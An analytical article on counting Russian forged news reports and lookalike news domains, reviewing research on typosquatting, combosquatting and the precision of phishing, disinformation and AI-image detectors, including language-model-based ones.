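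NewsGuard's analysts searched for fakes and attributed them to three Russian campaigns, Matryoshka, Storm-1516 and Doppelganger. The count therefore excludes investment scams and fakes produced by other governments. It includes some forgeries on lookalike domains as well as video. For example, VIGINUM traced fake Le Monde and Bild pages at lemonde.com.co and bild-news.ltd to Storm-1516. Other groups also flagged most of the fakes that Novaknown describes, which makes it less likely that NewsGuard mistook genuine or unrelated material for Russian forgeries.

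Missed fakes are a bigger problem. At a dozen videos a day, Matryoshka would make about 2,200 in six months, yet NewsGuard counted 421 forged reports from all three campaigns in the first half of 2026. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first three months of that year. Many of these videos would not count as forged news reports, because they pose as the FBI or show a supposed whistle-blower, but the gap is still wide enough that 906 is best read as a minimum.

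The ranking of brands may also depend on where NewsGuard looks. The company publishes in English, French, German and Italian, so its analysts could be more likely to notice a fake Libération video than one with the logo of a Hungarian or Armenian station.

### The 850 percent rise

NewsGuard counted 44 forged reports in the first half of 2025 and 421 in the first half of 2026, about 9.6 times as many. Its headline, that the tactic had "Surged by 850 Percent in the Last Year", matches those counts. The press soon covered the rise, including in Observador's *Fakenews. Aumentam reportagens falsas nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026), a news agency story of 29 September whose headline announced that such fakes were increasing.

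By 6 October NewsGuard had dropped the headline from the full report, according to Novaknown, a secondary source. Novaknown quotes an editor's note saying that the figure "may have overstated the uptick in activity", because the company's searches in 2025 were less rigorous than those in 2026.

A count of fakes is the number that exist multiplied by the share that searchers find. If searchers find a larger share, the count rises even if the campaigns produce no more fakes. The table applies this to NewsGuard's two figures, using hypothetical shares because nobody knows the real ones.

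| Share found, early 2025 | Share found, early 2026 | Fakes that existed, 2025 | Fakes that existed, 2026 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88 | 842 | 9.6 times as many |
| 25% | 50% | 176 | 842 | 4.8 times as many |
| 10% | 50% | 440 | 842 | 1.9 times as many |
| 5% | 50% | 880 | 842 | slightly fewer |

The same two counts, 44 and 421, could therefore reflect anything from a ninefold increase to a small decline. Choosing between the rows requires evidence from outside NewsGuard's count.

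VIGINUM documented 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), citing the newspaper Le Figaro, gives a total of at least 205 from August 2023 to July 2026. The rate therefore roughly doubled, from about four operations a month up to March 2025 to nearly eight a month after that.

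If forged reports also only doubled, NewsGuard's search in 2026 must have been about five times as thorough as in 2025. The comparison is loose because Storm-1516 is one campaign of three, an operation can include several forgeries or none, and VIGINUM may also have searched more thoroughly. But two organisations with different methods both found more activity, so a real increase is likely, though the evidence does not support a ninefold one.

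Election timing makes the comparison even less reliable. NewsGuard found that one pro-Kremlin campaign produced 31 fake news reports in a single week before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, equal to 70 percent of the total NewsGuard had counted in the first half of 2025. Two half-years can therefore differ greatly depending on which countries held elections.

NewsGuard could correct for some of this by running its 2026 searches on posts from early 2025. The 2025 count would probably still be too low, because platforms have had an extra year to delete posts and suspend accounts.

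Comparing two lists would give a better estimate of the total number of forged reports. Suppose a second group, working independently, found 200 forged reports from the first half of 2026, and 100 of them were also on NewsGuard's list. NewsGuard would then have found half of the second group's reports, and perhaps about half of all forged reports, which would put the total near 840. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. For forged reports, the estimate would tend to be too low, because the groups that track these campaigns read one another's work and their lists overlap more than independent ones would.

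## How many lookalike domains exist, and how many are fakes

Lookalike domains are easier to count than forged videos. Forged videos have no public register, so NewsGuard could count only the ones its analysts came across, but every working domain has an entry in the domain name system, and researchers can search billions of those entries. These searches find millions of names that resemble popular ones. Most of the domains show adverts or nothing. A few are dangerous, but nobody has measured how many copy a newspaper.

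### Counting the lookalikes of one newspaper

To count lookalike domains, a program generates variants of a real address, checks which ones exist, and requests a web page from each. Software or a person then looks at the pages and decides which are harmful.

The simplest lookalikes of washingtonpost.com contain one typing error. The name has 14 letters, and a domain name can use 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen, though not a hyphen at either end. A program can leave out any of the 14 letters, swap any of the 13 neighbouring pairs, replace a letter in 502 ways or insert a character in 539 ways. That makes 1,068 misspellings under .com alone. Allowing two errors gives several hundred thousand, and each of those could also exist under hundreds of other endings.

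The number of possible combosquatting domains has no upper limit, because people can add any word to an outlet's name. A program that looks for them can only try a list of likely words or search existing domains for the name.

A generator finds a lookalike domain only if it tries the change that produces it. Among real lookalikes of the Washington Post's domain, it finds washinqtonpost.com, which DomainTools (2019) listed, by replacing the "g" with a "q", and washingtonpost.pm by changing the ending. It finds washingtonpost.com.co only if its list of endings includes two-part ones, and washingtonposttoday.com only if its list of added words includes "today".

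Tools that generate lookalike domains usually start from an outlet's address, which may not match its name. The Los Angeles Times publishes at latimes.com, so a tool that generates ordinary variants of "latimes" would miss the fake losangelestimesnet.com.

In the second step, the program looks up each variant in the domain name system. A domain resolves if the lookup returns a numeric address. In the third step, an automated browser tries to load a page from each domain that resolves.

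In the fourth step, software takes a screenshot of each page and reduces it to a short code that is nearly the same for pages that look alike. Researchers can then sort hundreds of thousands of pages into groups and label each group once. Many of the domains are parked, meaning they show only adverts or a for-sale notice. The last step is usually to check the domains against a blocklist, such as Google's Safe Browsing.

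In *Squatspotting* (2025), Wung, Kranig and colleagues searched 3.3 billion records for lookalikes of 721 of the world's 1,000 most popular sites. They assembled the records from an internet-wide survey of domains, certificate transparency logs and their own queries, and found 2,305,556 lookalikes that resolved.

Of these, 608,188 (26 percent) had a working web page and went on to the screenshot stage. About 367,000 were parked, and some 10,000 redirected visitors to the real site or one like it. The remaining 230,390 had their own content, and Wung and colleagues classified them as legitimate sites unrelated to the brand, such as amazon-rainforest-tours.org. They had already set aside 5,739 domains as malicious, about 0.25 percent of the total. Safe Browsing listed 3,727 of those, and the other 2,012 shared servers with known malicious domains and showed the same pages.

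This method has no category for a cloned newspaper. If Safe Browsing had not listed it, a copy of the Washington Post would have counted as one of the 230,390 legitimate sites because it showed a page of its own. Even then, the copy would have needed a visible front page, which washingtonpost.pm did not have.

Nobody has published such a count for the Post, but rates from other brands give a rough idea. *Study finds 28,000 fake domains mimic top websites* (Williams, 2026) reports figures from Decodo, a company that sells web data. Decodo generated about 23,000 variants each for most of the 20 popular sites it studied. The share registered by third parties ranged from 4 percent for Netflix and Temu to 13 percent for Microsoft's Live.com. The table applies the lowest rate to the Post and takes the later rates from Wung and colleagues. It counts every registered variant as one that resolves.

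| Step | Rate applied | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Possible variants | | 23,000 |
| Registered by someone else | 4% | 920 |
| Show a web page | 26% | 243 |
| Have their own content, not adverts or a redirect | 38% | 92 |
| Copy the Post's design | unknown | unknown |
| Known to be malicious | 0.25% of the 920 | 2 |

To fill in the missing row, somebody would have to open the 92 sites and compare them with the Post's own site. The rates come from technology and shopping brands, which attract fraudsters looking for passwords and card numbers, so the Post's figures could be quite different. But the general pattern probably holds, because most variants of any well-known name don't exist, and most of those that do are idle or commercial.

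### Misspellings of less popular names

Less popular websites also have lookalike domains, so small newspapers may have them too. In *The Long “Taile” of Typosquatting Domain Names* (2014), Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues searched the .com registry's March 2013 list of about 106 million domains for one-character misspellings of the .com sites among the world's million most popular. They found 4.7 million, and only 6.8 percent of these resembled one of the 10,000 most popular sites.

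Many of the matches were coincidences, since two short names can easily differ by one letter. Szurdi and colleagues inspected 4,000 domains by hand and found that most apparent typos of the top sites were real typos rather than coincidences, but only around half were for less popular sites. The real typos also included domains that the brand's owner had bought for protection. They estimated that 20 percent of all .com domains, about 21 million, were real typos of some other name.

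Most of these typo domains made money from adverts. Szurdi and colleagues checked them against 12 blocklists and found that they were less likely to appear than the popular sites they imitated. On Google's list, 0.16 percent of the real typo domains had a malware warning, compared with 1.9 percent of the popular sites. Some of that difference may be due to popular sites that received warnings because criminals had hacked them.

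Regional papers therefore probably have typosquatters too. But typosquatters who want advertising money only need visitors who mistype an address. They don't need to fabricate articles, so the number of misspelled domains is weak evidence of how many propaganda sites exist.

### Names with added words

Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) carried out the first large study of combosquatting in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Because no program can list every word that could be added to a trademark, they searched 468 billion domain name records, covering almost six years, for names containing one of 268 trademarks. They found 2.7 million, or about 10,000 per trademark on average.

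On a typical day, combosquatted domains, which add words to a name, outnumbered misspelled ones by almost 100 to 1. Wung and colleagues later found a ratio of only about 7 to 1 between combosquatted domains and those with a single typing error, among domains that kept the original ending. Among domains that also changed the ending, misspellings outnumbered combosquatted names. Their count of combosquatted domains is probably less complete than their count of misspellings, because they could generate misspellings exhaustively but, like Kintis and colleagues, could find added words only in existing records.

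People who register these names choose words that suit the business, and for news brands the most frequent included "news", "online" and "media". Real companies also register such names, which makes the fakes hard to tell from genuine addresses. Kintis and colleagues give the example of paypal-prepaid.com, which belonged to PayPal. They advise companies to stop the practice because it teaches customers to trust any address with the brand in it.

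Their list included 32 trademarks in a category called "News", among them nytimes.com. The results don't show how many domains imitated newspapers, because the category also included Reddit, a discussion site, and the published breakdown of abuse for "News" covers only Reddit.

Kintis and colleagues then visited about 1.1 million of the domains to look for phishing. They found 40,299 with a login form, grouped these by appearance, and identified 174 phishing sites. More than half imitated Facebook or Apple's iCloud. Cloned newspaper sites don't need a login form, so this search would have missed most of them.

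The estimated share of harmful domains also depends on what counts as harm. Kintis and colleagues labelled a sample of pages by hand and classed 13.4 percent of domains as malicious, over 50 times the rate that Wung and colleagues reported. But 70 percent of those malicious domains were trademark abuse, such as shops using a famous name. Phishing and social engineering, which covers fake surveys and other scams, made up about 15 percent of the malicious domains, or roughly 2 percent of all domains.

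A count based on names alone would include harmful domains that contain a news brand but may have nothing to do with fake news. For example, Kintis and colleagues list reuters-press.com among the domains that a hacking group called Pawn Storm used in 2016, and pnbcnews.ru as a control point for a network of infected computers.

### Lookalikes of ordinary companies

Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa has worked on two studies of lookalike domains that target businesses. The first, from 2020, covered domains that replace letters with similar-looking ones, such as q for g, "rn" for m and "vv" for w. Criminals use these domains for invoice fraud. They email a company's customer from an almost identical address and ask for payment to a different bank account.

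In *Ten years of attacks on companies using visual impersonation of domain names*, Simpson, Moore and Clayton started with 269,759 .com domains belonging to medium and large companies. Their rules produced 249 million possible lookalikes. People registered 21,031 of these between 2009 and 2019, affecting about 7 percent of the companies. By their count, williams.com could have had 24 such lookalikes, and three existed.

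The share of possible lookalikes that were registered, less than one in 10,000, is misleading. One company's name accounted for more than 64 million of the possible lookalikes, while the median name had nine. The share depends heavily on how many unlikely names the program generates, so Decodo's 4 to 13 percent doesn't mean that people imitate big technology brands a thousand times as thoroughly as ordinary companies.

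The count of 21,031 lookalikes also understates the scale of these criminals' activity. Simpson and colleagues looked up 43 email addresses that had been used to register several lookalikes. Those addresses accounted for 653 domains in their data but had been used to register 11,388 altogether. Many of the others used tricks that the rules did not cover, such as inserting an extra l into a long name. Companies had done little to protect themselves. Only 140 of the lookalikes appeared to have been registered by the company they imitated.

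Four years later, Simpson and Moore, in *Identifying Subdomain Doppelgänger Attacks against Companies*, studied domains that imitate a company's subdomains. (The title does not refer to the Russian Doppelgänger campaign.) If a company runs its email at mail.victim.com, a criminal can register mail-victim.com. Simpson and Moore generated 542 million such names for 238,761 companies and found that people had registered 84,952 of them, or 0.016 percent, between 2009 and 2022. The registered names affected 10.2 percent of the companies.

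Simpson and Moore call these registrations attacks, but they identified them by domain name and did not check what each site showed. Nearly a quarter (20,029) have "www" in front of the company's name, with or without a hyphen. People often leave out the dot after "www" by mistake, so some of these may be ordinary typosquatting to earn advertising money.

Both studies show why the third step of the counting sequence, which keeps only domains with working web pages, can discard dangerous ones. Someone who only wants to send email from washinqtonpost.com, perhaps posing as a reporter, doesn't need a website there.

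### The 2026 study of malicious domains

The studies described so far started with brands and looked for lookalike domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) instead started with known malicious domains and looked for brands in their names. It collected 1,520,050 domains from VirusTotal, a service that checks web addresses with many security scanners. VirusTotal first recorded each domain between January and May 2026, and at least five scanners had flagged it.

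The researchers removed 162,129 domains that probably belonged to legitimate sites taken over by hackers. They put a domain in this group if its site was popular or if it was at least three years old when VirusTotal first recorded it. That left 1,357,921 attack domains, which criminals had presumably registered themselves. Four registrars had sold more than 36 percent of them. Nearly 78 percent belonged to batches, meaning five or more attack domains from the same registrar on the same day. That threshold is low for a large registrar, where five unrelated criminals could easily buy domains on one day. It would also miss small purchases, such as the three clones that Doppelganger's operators bought within two hours in May 2025.

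To find brands, Mashood and Nabeel took the 10,000 most popular sites and extracted the main part of each address, such as "paypal" from paypal.com. They dropped names shorter than four characters and names that were also English words, which left 7,154. They then checked whether each attack domain contained one of these names.

They found the names of 2,569 brands in 114,034 attack domains, or 8.4 percent. WhatsApp was the most common, with 19,511 domains. Next came "logi", with 5,900, which they attribute to the computer accessories maker Logitech. But "logi" is also the start of "login", a word phishing sites use constantly, so many of those domains were probably unrelated to Logitech. Google followed with 2,302, Coinbase with 2,028 and the betting company Bet365 with 1,547.

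The method finds a domain only if it contains the brand's whole name, so it misses most misspellings, such as bloomberq.com, which replaces the final "g" in "bloomberg" with a "q". The 8.4 percent therefore leaves out many deliberate imitations. It also includes some accidental matches, and it's unclear which error is larger.

### Why short names disappear

The filter makes the 8.4 percent a particularly poor guide to news. BBC and CNN, with three letters each, are too short to appear among the 2,569 brands, as is Deutsche Welle's dw.com. Libération's liberation.fr is excluded because "liberation" is an English word. All four outlets are among the ten names that appeared most often on forged reports in NewsGuard's count, and together they account for 119 of the 906.

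Other outlets are left out for different reasons. Mashood and Nabeel define the brand as the second-to-last part of the address. Taken literally, that makes the brand "co" for both walla.co.il and bbc.co.uk, which is too short to keep. Small papers such as the Yorkshire Post are unlikely to be among the 10,000 most popular sites.

The filter is justified because short names can match unrelated domains. Kintis and colleagues excluded AT&T because "att" also appears in "attorney" and "attack", and Bing because it appears in "plumbing". Many malicious domains are also random strings, which can contain a short name by chance. If all 1.36 million attack domains were random ten-letter strings, about 600 would contain "bbc", compared with about 20 for any particular four-letter name.

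Such a rule is worse for news organisations than for most industries, because so many broadcasters use initials. The other studies have similar rules, and some cover only .com domains. For each study, the table gives a domain imitating a news outlet, taken from earlier cases, that the study's rules would have excluded.

| Study | Shortest name included | Endings searched | A fake it could not count |
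|---|---|---|---|
| Szurdi and colleagues | five characters | .com | bild.work |
| Kintis and colleagues | judged by hand | all | bloomberq.com |
| Simpson and colleagues | no minimum | .com | lesoir.info |
| Simpson and Moore | three characters | .com | washingtonpost.pm |
| Wung and colleagues | six characters | all | walla.ist |
| Mashood and Nabeel | four characters | all | bbcnewsdaily.com |

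Even with BBC and CNN added back, Mashood and Nabeel's data could still miss fakes, because it includes only domains that at least five scanners had flagged. Security scanners look mainly for malware and phishing, so five of them might never flag a cloned newspaper that only publishes false articles, whatever the length of its name.

For these reasons, nobody can calculate a figure for news by taking a share of the 114,034. But Mashood and Nabeel have published their data, so a researcher could search it for news outlets and check the short names by hand. This would give a minimum number of news lookalikes that scanners flag as malicious.

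### Counts for news outlets

The only published counts that start from a list of named outlets are old ones from DomainTools. In February 2019 the company announced it had found nearly 200 fraudulent domains resembling the addresses of leading American media. Its examples included usatosday.com, bistonglobe.com and nytimesofficial.com. The list of outlets included both newspapers, such as The New York Times, and the computer security publications CSO and Krebs on Security, but the announcement did not give the total number of outlets.

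Infosecurity Magazine's undated article *Fake News Domains Spoof UK News Sites* reports a similar search by DomainTools for five British outlets: BBC News, Sky News, ITV News, the Guardian and the Daily Mail. The search found 197 domains, or about 39 per outlet, including bbcnew.info and theguarsian.com. Unlike the academic studies, it included a three-letter broadcaster.

The numbers don't establish the article's claim that the domains existed to spread fake news. DomainTools counted the British domains because they scored over 70 on its own risk scale. It explained in its American announcement that scores from 70 to 99 mean a domain is close to malicious infrastructure. A domain that showed only adverts could qualify because it shared servers with a phishing site. DomainTools also sells a product that finds lookalike domains, so it had a commercial reason to present them as a threat.

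No newer census of lookalikes for a fixed list of news outlets appears to exist, although a security company may have published one that drew little notice. The more recent figures count scam sites that imitate news, whatever their address, so some may be on domains that look nothing like a broadcaster's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake News Sites Mimicking CNN, BBC and CNBC* reports that the security company CTM360 found over 17,000 of these sites in July 2025, more than 10,000 of them aimed at the Middle East. The sites used invented stories about public figures to promote fraudulent investments, as The Record's *Fake CNN and BBC sites used to push investment scams* also describes.

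Investigators of political campaigns find far fewer clones than CTM360 did. Qurium listed just over 50 domains for the whole Doppelganger network in 2022, when it was imitating at least 17 outlets, or about three per outlet. If both counts are roughly right, most websites that imitate news organisations are probably run for money, and a census that did not separate scams from propaganda would mostly count scams.

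A new census could cover the 163 outlets on NewsGuard's list, searching for lookalikes of their initials, full names and addresses under every domain ending. At the rates in the Washington Post example, those outlets would have about 150,000 registered lookalikes, about 15,000 of them showing content of their own. A small team could do the work, since Kintis and colleagues sorted 40,299 pages into 7,845 groups by appearance. The team would still miss cloaked sites unless it visited them from the target country with the full link to an article.

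## How fakes are detected

A detector has to find fakes among new websites while people are still visiting the fakes, whereas a census of lookalikes can take months. Somebody also has to check the detector's alarms. Three figures describe how well it works. Recall is the share of fakes it catches, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless sites it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right.

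Precision depends heavily on how rare the fakes are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lookalike domains are active fakes. A detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half its alarms are wrong. If only 10 of the domains were fakes, about nine in ten of the same detector's alarms would be wrong.

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of fake and genuine sites. The same detector would then have a precision of 99 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to how many alarms a newspaper's staff would have to dismiss. Researchers have also tested nearly all of these detectors on phishing pages. The main exception is the work of Hounsel and colleagues on disinformation sites.

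### Names in registrations and certificate logs

A fake site's address usually becomes public before anything else about it. Companies that issue security certificates record them in certificate transparency logs, because the main browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs. A program can read new entries as they arrive and compare each address with the names of known outlets. The logs can also contain addresses that registration lists leave out. For example, CopyCop's mirror at actualitespourtous.fr.expressactus.fr is a subdomain with no registration of its own, but a certificate for it would normally name the full address.

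*DomainLynx* (2024) uses a language model to judge whether a new domain name imitates a known one, instead of generating misspellings. It was 94.7 percent accurate on a labelled set. In a month of live use, it flagged 34,359 of about 2.1 million names as suspicious, which is more than 1,100 flagged names a day. About 86 percent of these imitated sites outside the 1,000 most popular, which suggests the method could help regional papers. The flagged names are only potential fakes, because the system doesn't check the pages themselves.

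Domain names don't help identify the throwaway sites linked in Doppelganger's posts, because they don't resemble a newspaper's. Phishing detection has a similar problem. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads only web addresses. It had the best accuracy on a standard benchmark, but it caught only 80 percent of phishing links gathered from social media, where many go through link shorteners or lead to pages on Google Sites.

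### Comparing the page with the real one

Phishpedia, a 2021 detector by Lin, Liu and colleagues, looks for a company's logo on a site that doesn't belong to that company. It takes a screenshot of the page, finds the logo and compares it with a stored list of logos and their legitimate domains. The researchers ran it for 30 days on a live feed of new certificates and found 1,704 new phishing sites. No VirusTotal scanner had reported 1,113 of them.

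Its successor, PhishIntention, also checks whether the page asks for a password or other credentials. Liu, Lin and colleagues report in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* that it found 1,942 new phishing pages with 139 false alarms, a precision of about 93 percent. The best older detector found a similar number of phishing pages but raised 1,033 false alarms.

Detectors performed worse in independent tests. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several visual detectors on 451,514 phishing pages. Phishpedia caught 88 percent of the pages that imitated brands on its list, but 70 percent when pages imitating other brands were included. It also flagged 16 percent of 2,500 harmless pages. Those pages were monthly snapshots of only 100 sites, so one site that confused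 the detector could produce 25 false alarms.

PhishIntention flagged none of the harmless pages, but it missed 51 percent of a sample of 4,190 phishing pages, 2,155 of which did not ask for credentials. To prevent false alarms, the detector ignores pages that do not ask for credentials, and a cloned newspaper usually does not ask for them.

A later system, PhishLLM, replaced the stored list with a language model, which can often supply the right address for a logo without such a list. In field studies it found 1,340 previously unreported phishing pages, against 178 and 107 for the two older detectors. *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that flags an ordinary website only if the logo and the address do not match, the page asks for credentials, and Google has not indexed the domain. Doppelganger's clones of October 2026 would probably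 meet only the first condition, because they were made to be read rather than to collect credentials, and Google had already indexed their articles.

A news organisation could drop the other two conditions and search for its masthead at web addresses other than its own. Phishpedia needs no training on phishing samples, so adding Le Point would mainly mean adding its logo and domain. The broader search would produce more false alarms, since press reviews, news aggregators and companies advertising their media coverage all display newspaper logos. Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach.

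Phishers also evade logo detectors by removing the logo or changing its font or colour. Pages written by language models often lack a usable logo. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84 percent of such pages in its tests reproduced the brand's name, but only 18 percent reproduced its logo. Someone cloning a newspaper has less freedom to remove or alter the logo, because the copy would hardly pass for the original without a recognisable masthead.

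### Registration and hosting records

Hounsel and colleagues looked for signs of a disinformation site that are available before it publishes any articles. They collected 551 disinformation sites, 553 news sites and 555 other sites, and recorded 33 features of each site's domain, certificate and hosting. The disinformation sites more often used the cheap registrars Namecheap and Enom, mass-market hosts and new domain endings such as .news. Real news sites tended to have old registrations with distant expiry dates. Server location helped little because most sites of every kind were hosted in the United States.

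The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its area under the curve for disinformation sites was 0.95, meaning that it would rate a random disinformation site as more suspicious than a random site of another kind 95 percent of the time.

The program performed much worse in live use. Over five days it classified 1,326,151 websites, and Hounsel and colleagues checked 100 that it had labelled as disinformation. About 95 of those labels were wrong (a precision of 0.05), so a moderator would have to check about 20 labelled sites to find one disinformation site. They still thought the program could plausibly be used, because a person could dismiss the false alarms quickly. The pilot also found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

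Rarity is probably the main reason for the drop, as in the illustration, but the training data may also have contributed. Only about 34 percent of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, compared with all of the news sites, so the program could have partly learned to recognise abandoned websites.

This approach doesn't need a real newspaper for comparison, so it could find CopyCop's invented outlets as well as clones. Some of its signals are hard to hide. The most informative feature was a news word in the domain, and a fake paper would be less convincing without one. To evade the features based on a domain's age, an operator has to plan ahead or buy an old domain. Doppelganger's operators were evidently willing to wait, since they held three clones in reserve for 17 months.

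### Language models that read the page

Newer detectors give a general-purpose language model the page's code, its address and often a screenshot. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested this on 19,131 phishing pages. GPT 4.1 caught 94 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 90 percent. Phishpedia caught 35 percent of the same pages and PhishIntention 28 percent. Their original brand lists covered only 53 of the 253 brands in the test, but with a longer list Phishpedia still caught only 43 percent.

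The language models were less reliable on 243 harmless sites. GPT 4.1 wrongly flagged seven and returned "uncertain" for another 54. Gemini flagged 15.

Amazon uses a language model agent in live defence. Chen and colleagues describe how the agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far. It can read the page's text, inspect the screenshot or a single image, search the web, or follow links hidden in the page. It stores past investigations and can reuse their verdicts for similar pages. Each week it handles about 60,000 addresses already thought to be high-risk, with a recall of 91 percent.

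Chen and colleagues prioritized recall because outside services check whatever the agent flags. On a benchmark of 5,000 phishing and 5,000 harmless addresses, the agent caught almost 99 percent of the phishing addresses. Its overall accuracy was 93 percent, which implies that it also flagged about one in eight harmless addresses.

The table applies these laboratory error rates to the illustrative 10,000 lookalikes, of which 100 are fakes.

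| Detector | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (95% and 1%) | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| PhishIntention | 28 | 41 | 41% |
| GPT 4.1 | 94 | 285 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 611 | 13% |
| Phishpedia | 35 | 244 | 13% |
| Amazon's agent | 99 | 1,238 | 7% |

The figures in these rows are rough. PhishIntention's false alarm rate is based on one flagged site out of 243, and GPT 4.1 would also leave about 2,200 harmless sites undecided. Newer models may do better. The table also applies results from phishing pages to cloned newspapers, on which the detectors are unlikely to do as well.

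Small language models are cheaper, and an organisation can run them on its own computers. In *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025) compared 15 of them on 500 phishing and 500 harmless sites, using only the pages' code. The small models did worse than the leading commercial models, but the researchers consider them a workable alternative.

The study justifies using equal numbers of fake and real pages by saying that a language model judges each page separately. That is a good argument for recall and the false alarm rate, but not for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The hypothetical detector would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a balanced set and 0.65 on the 10,000 lookalikes. Earlier studies of language models reported F1 scores from 0.72 to 0.99, typically on balanced sets, so scores in live use would probably be lower.

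Computing needs and speed also limit where these detectors can run. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) argues that detectors which compare pages with outside references need too much computing and infrastructure for large-scale, real-time use. Amazon's agent took about 4.5 seconds per address in a test. At that speed, one machine would need 108 days to examine the 2.1 million names that *DomainLynx* processed in a month. In practice, a faster filter has to screen the names first, and any fake it misses never reaches the better detector.

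### From one fake to the others

Once investigators have confirmed one fake, they can search for sites that share something with it, such as a server, a certificate, a registration account or a page template. The strength of the link depends on how rare the shared item is. Two clones behind the same redirect server probably have the same operator, but two sites on GoDaddy's servers may be unrelated. Hounsel and colleagues found that some cheap hosts put many customers' domains on one certificate, so even sites that share a certificate may have different operators.

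Hyperlinks can also reveal a network. *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022) mapped links between sites and found clusters in which every site linked to every other. One consisted of seven supposed regional news sites controlled by the American company Metric Media News. That company's sites made up 36 percent of the disinformation domains in the study, so the researchers worried that their classifier had mostly learned to recognise one publisher.

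Hyperlinks are less useful for finding clones, because a clone links to the newspaper it copies. A map of links would place walla.ist next to the real Walla! rather than next to lepoint.fyi. Every search of this kind also needs a confirmed fake to start from, which usually has to come from another method or from a reader.

### Why cloned newspapers are harder to catch than phishing pages

The lack of a login form on a cloned article affects language models as well as visual detectors. Ji and Kim examined 100 phishing pages that GPT 4.1 had classified as harmless, and in every case the model's explanation cited a lack of phishing signals. False alarms came mainly from harmless pages that asked for personal data. A cloned article that doesn't ask for any would therefore tend to be classified as safe.

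Copying a real site may help a fake evade detection. *PhishClone* (2022) points out that a scanner which looks for suspicious elements in a page's code should, in theory, give a faithful copy the same score as the original. The risk is greatest for lesser-known sites, including many regional papers, whose logos are not on any detector's list.

A detector could look for propaganda in the text instead, but the text is often lawful opinion. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) tested this approach on social media posts about German politics. The prompt described Doppelganger, Storm-1516 and other campaigns, and instructed the model not to flag ordinary criticism of the government. A person then judged 100 flagged posts and 100 unflagged ones. On this sample, precision was 0.66 and recall was 0.92.

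In one wrongly flagged post, the writer said they would vote for a party only if it promised "remigration". The model matched this to a known propaganda theme, but the human judge saw it as a private citizen's radical opinion. A clone of Bild could publish the same opinion and deceive readers by using Bild's masthead.

The recall figure is also inflated, because half the checked posts were ones the model had flagged. Schneider and colleagues say they kept about a tenth of all posts. At that rate, 1,000 posts would include 66 manipulative ones that the model caught and about 54 that it missed, a recall of 55 percent. Schneider and colleagues had also left out borderline posts.

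Cloaking, which phishers also use, can keep a detector from seeing the page at all. *PhishClone* cites a study of 100,000 phishing sites, 31 percent of which hid their content with code running in the visitor's browser. Doppelganger's copy of Fox News at foxnews.cx, like washingtonpost.pm, had a front page that was blank or showed an error, according to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025). A scanner that found the domain in a certificate log would have requested the front page and recorded an empty site.

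Scans can also miss fake sites that stay dormant after registration. A phishing page generally has to start collecting passwords before somebody blocks it, so a scan soon after registration has a fair chance of catching it. But a scan of lepoint.fyi in its first week would probably have found nothing. To catch such sites, monitors would have to keep revisiting the domains for more than a year, from inside the target country and preferably through links taken from social media posts.

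### Tools that claim to spot AI-made media

Forged reports often have no domain to inspect, so journalists and readers turn to tools marketed as able to recognise AI-made images and video. In the NewsGuard audit *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of these tools on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. They also used AI to make two altered versions of each photograph, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a changed meaning, for instance through an added missile strike.

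| Tool | Authentic photos called AI-made | Retouched photos called AI-made | Falsified photos called AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

Overall, the tools labeled authentic photographs as AI-made 13 percent of the time. The two tools that never made this mistake caught the fewest falsified pictures. The ranking is uncertain because each group had only 15 photographs, so one picture moves a score by almost seven percentage points. Hive's last figure is also doubtful, because the audit gives it as nine pictures out of 15, which would be 60 percent.

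The tools seem to test for different things. At least one gave a different result from the others on 35 of the 45 images, and their results on retouched photographs suggest that each distinguishes editing from fabrication differently. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, blur and unusual lighting can cause false alarms, and that news pictures from war zones often have several of these.

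People can use a detector's false alarm as propaganda. After rumours that an Iranian strike had killed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself in a café. The detection tool Hive rated the video 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Social media users then cited the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues confirmed that the video was real by comparing it with other pictures of the café.

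AI companies' own detectors have produced both false positives and false negatives. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google then updated the tool. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos* (Sarwar, 2026) reports a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed more than half of the pictures from Meta's own generator after they were cropped.

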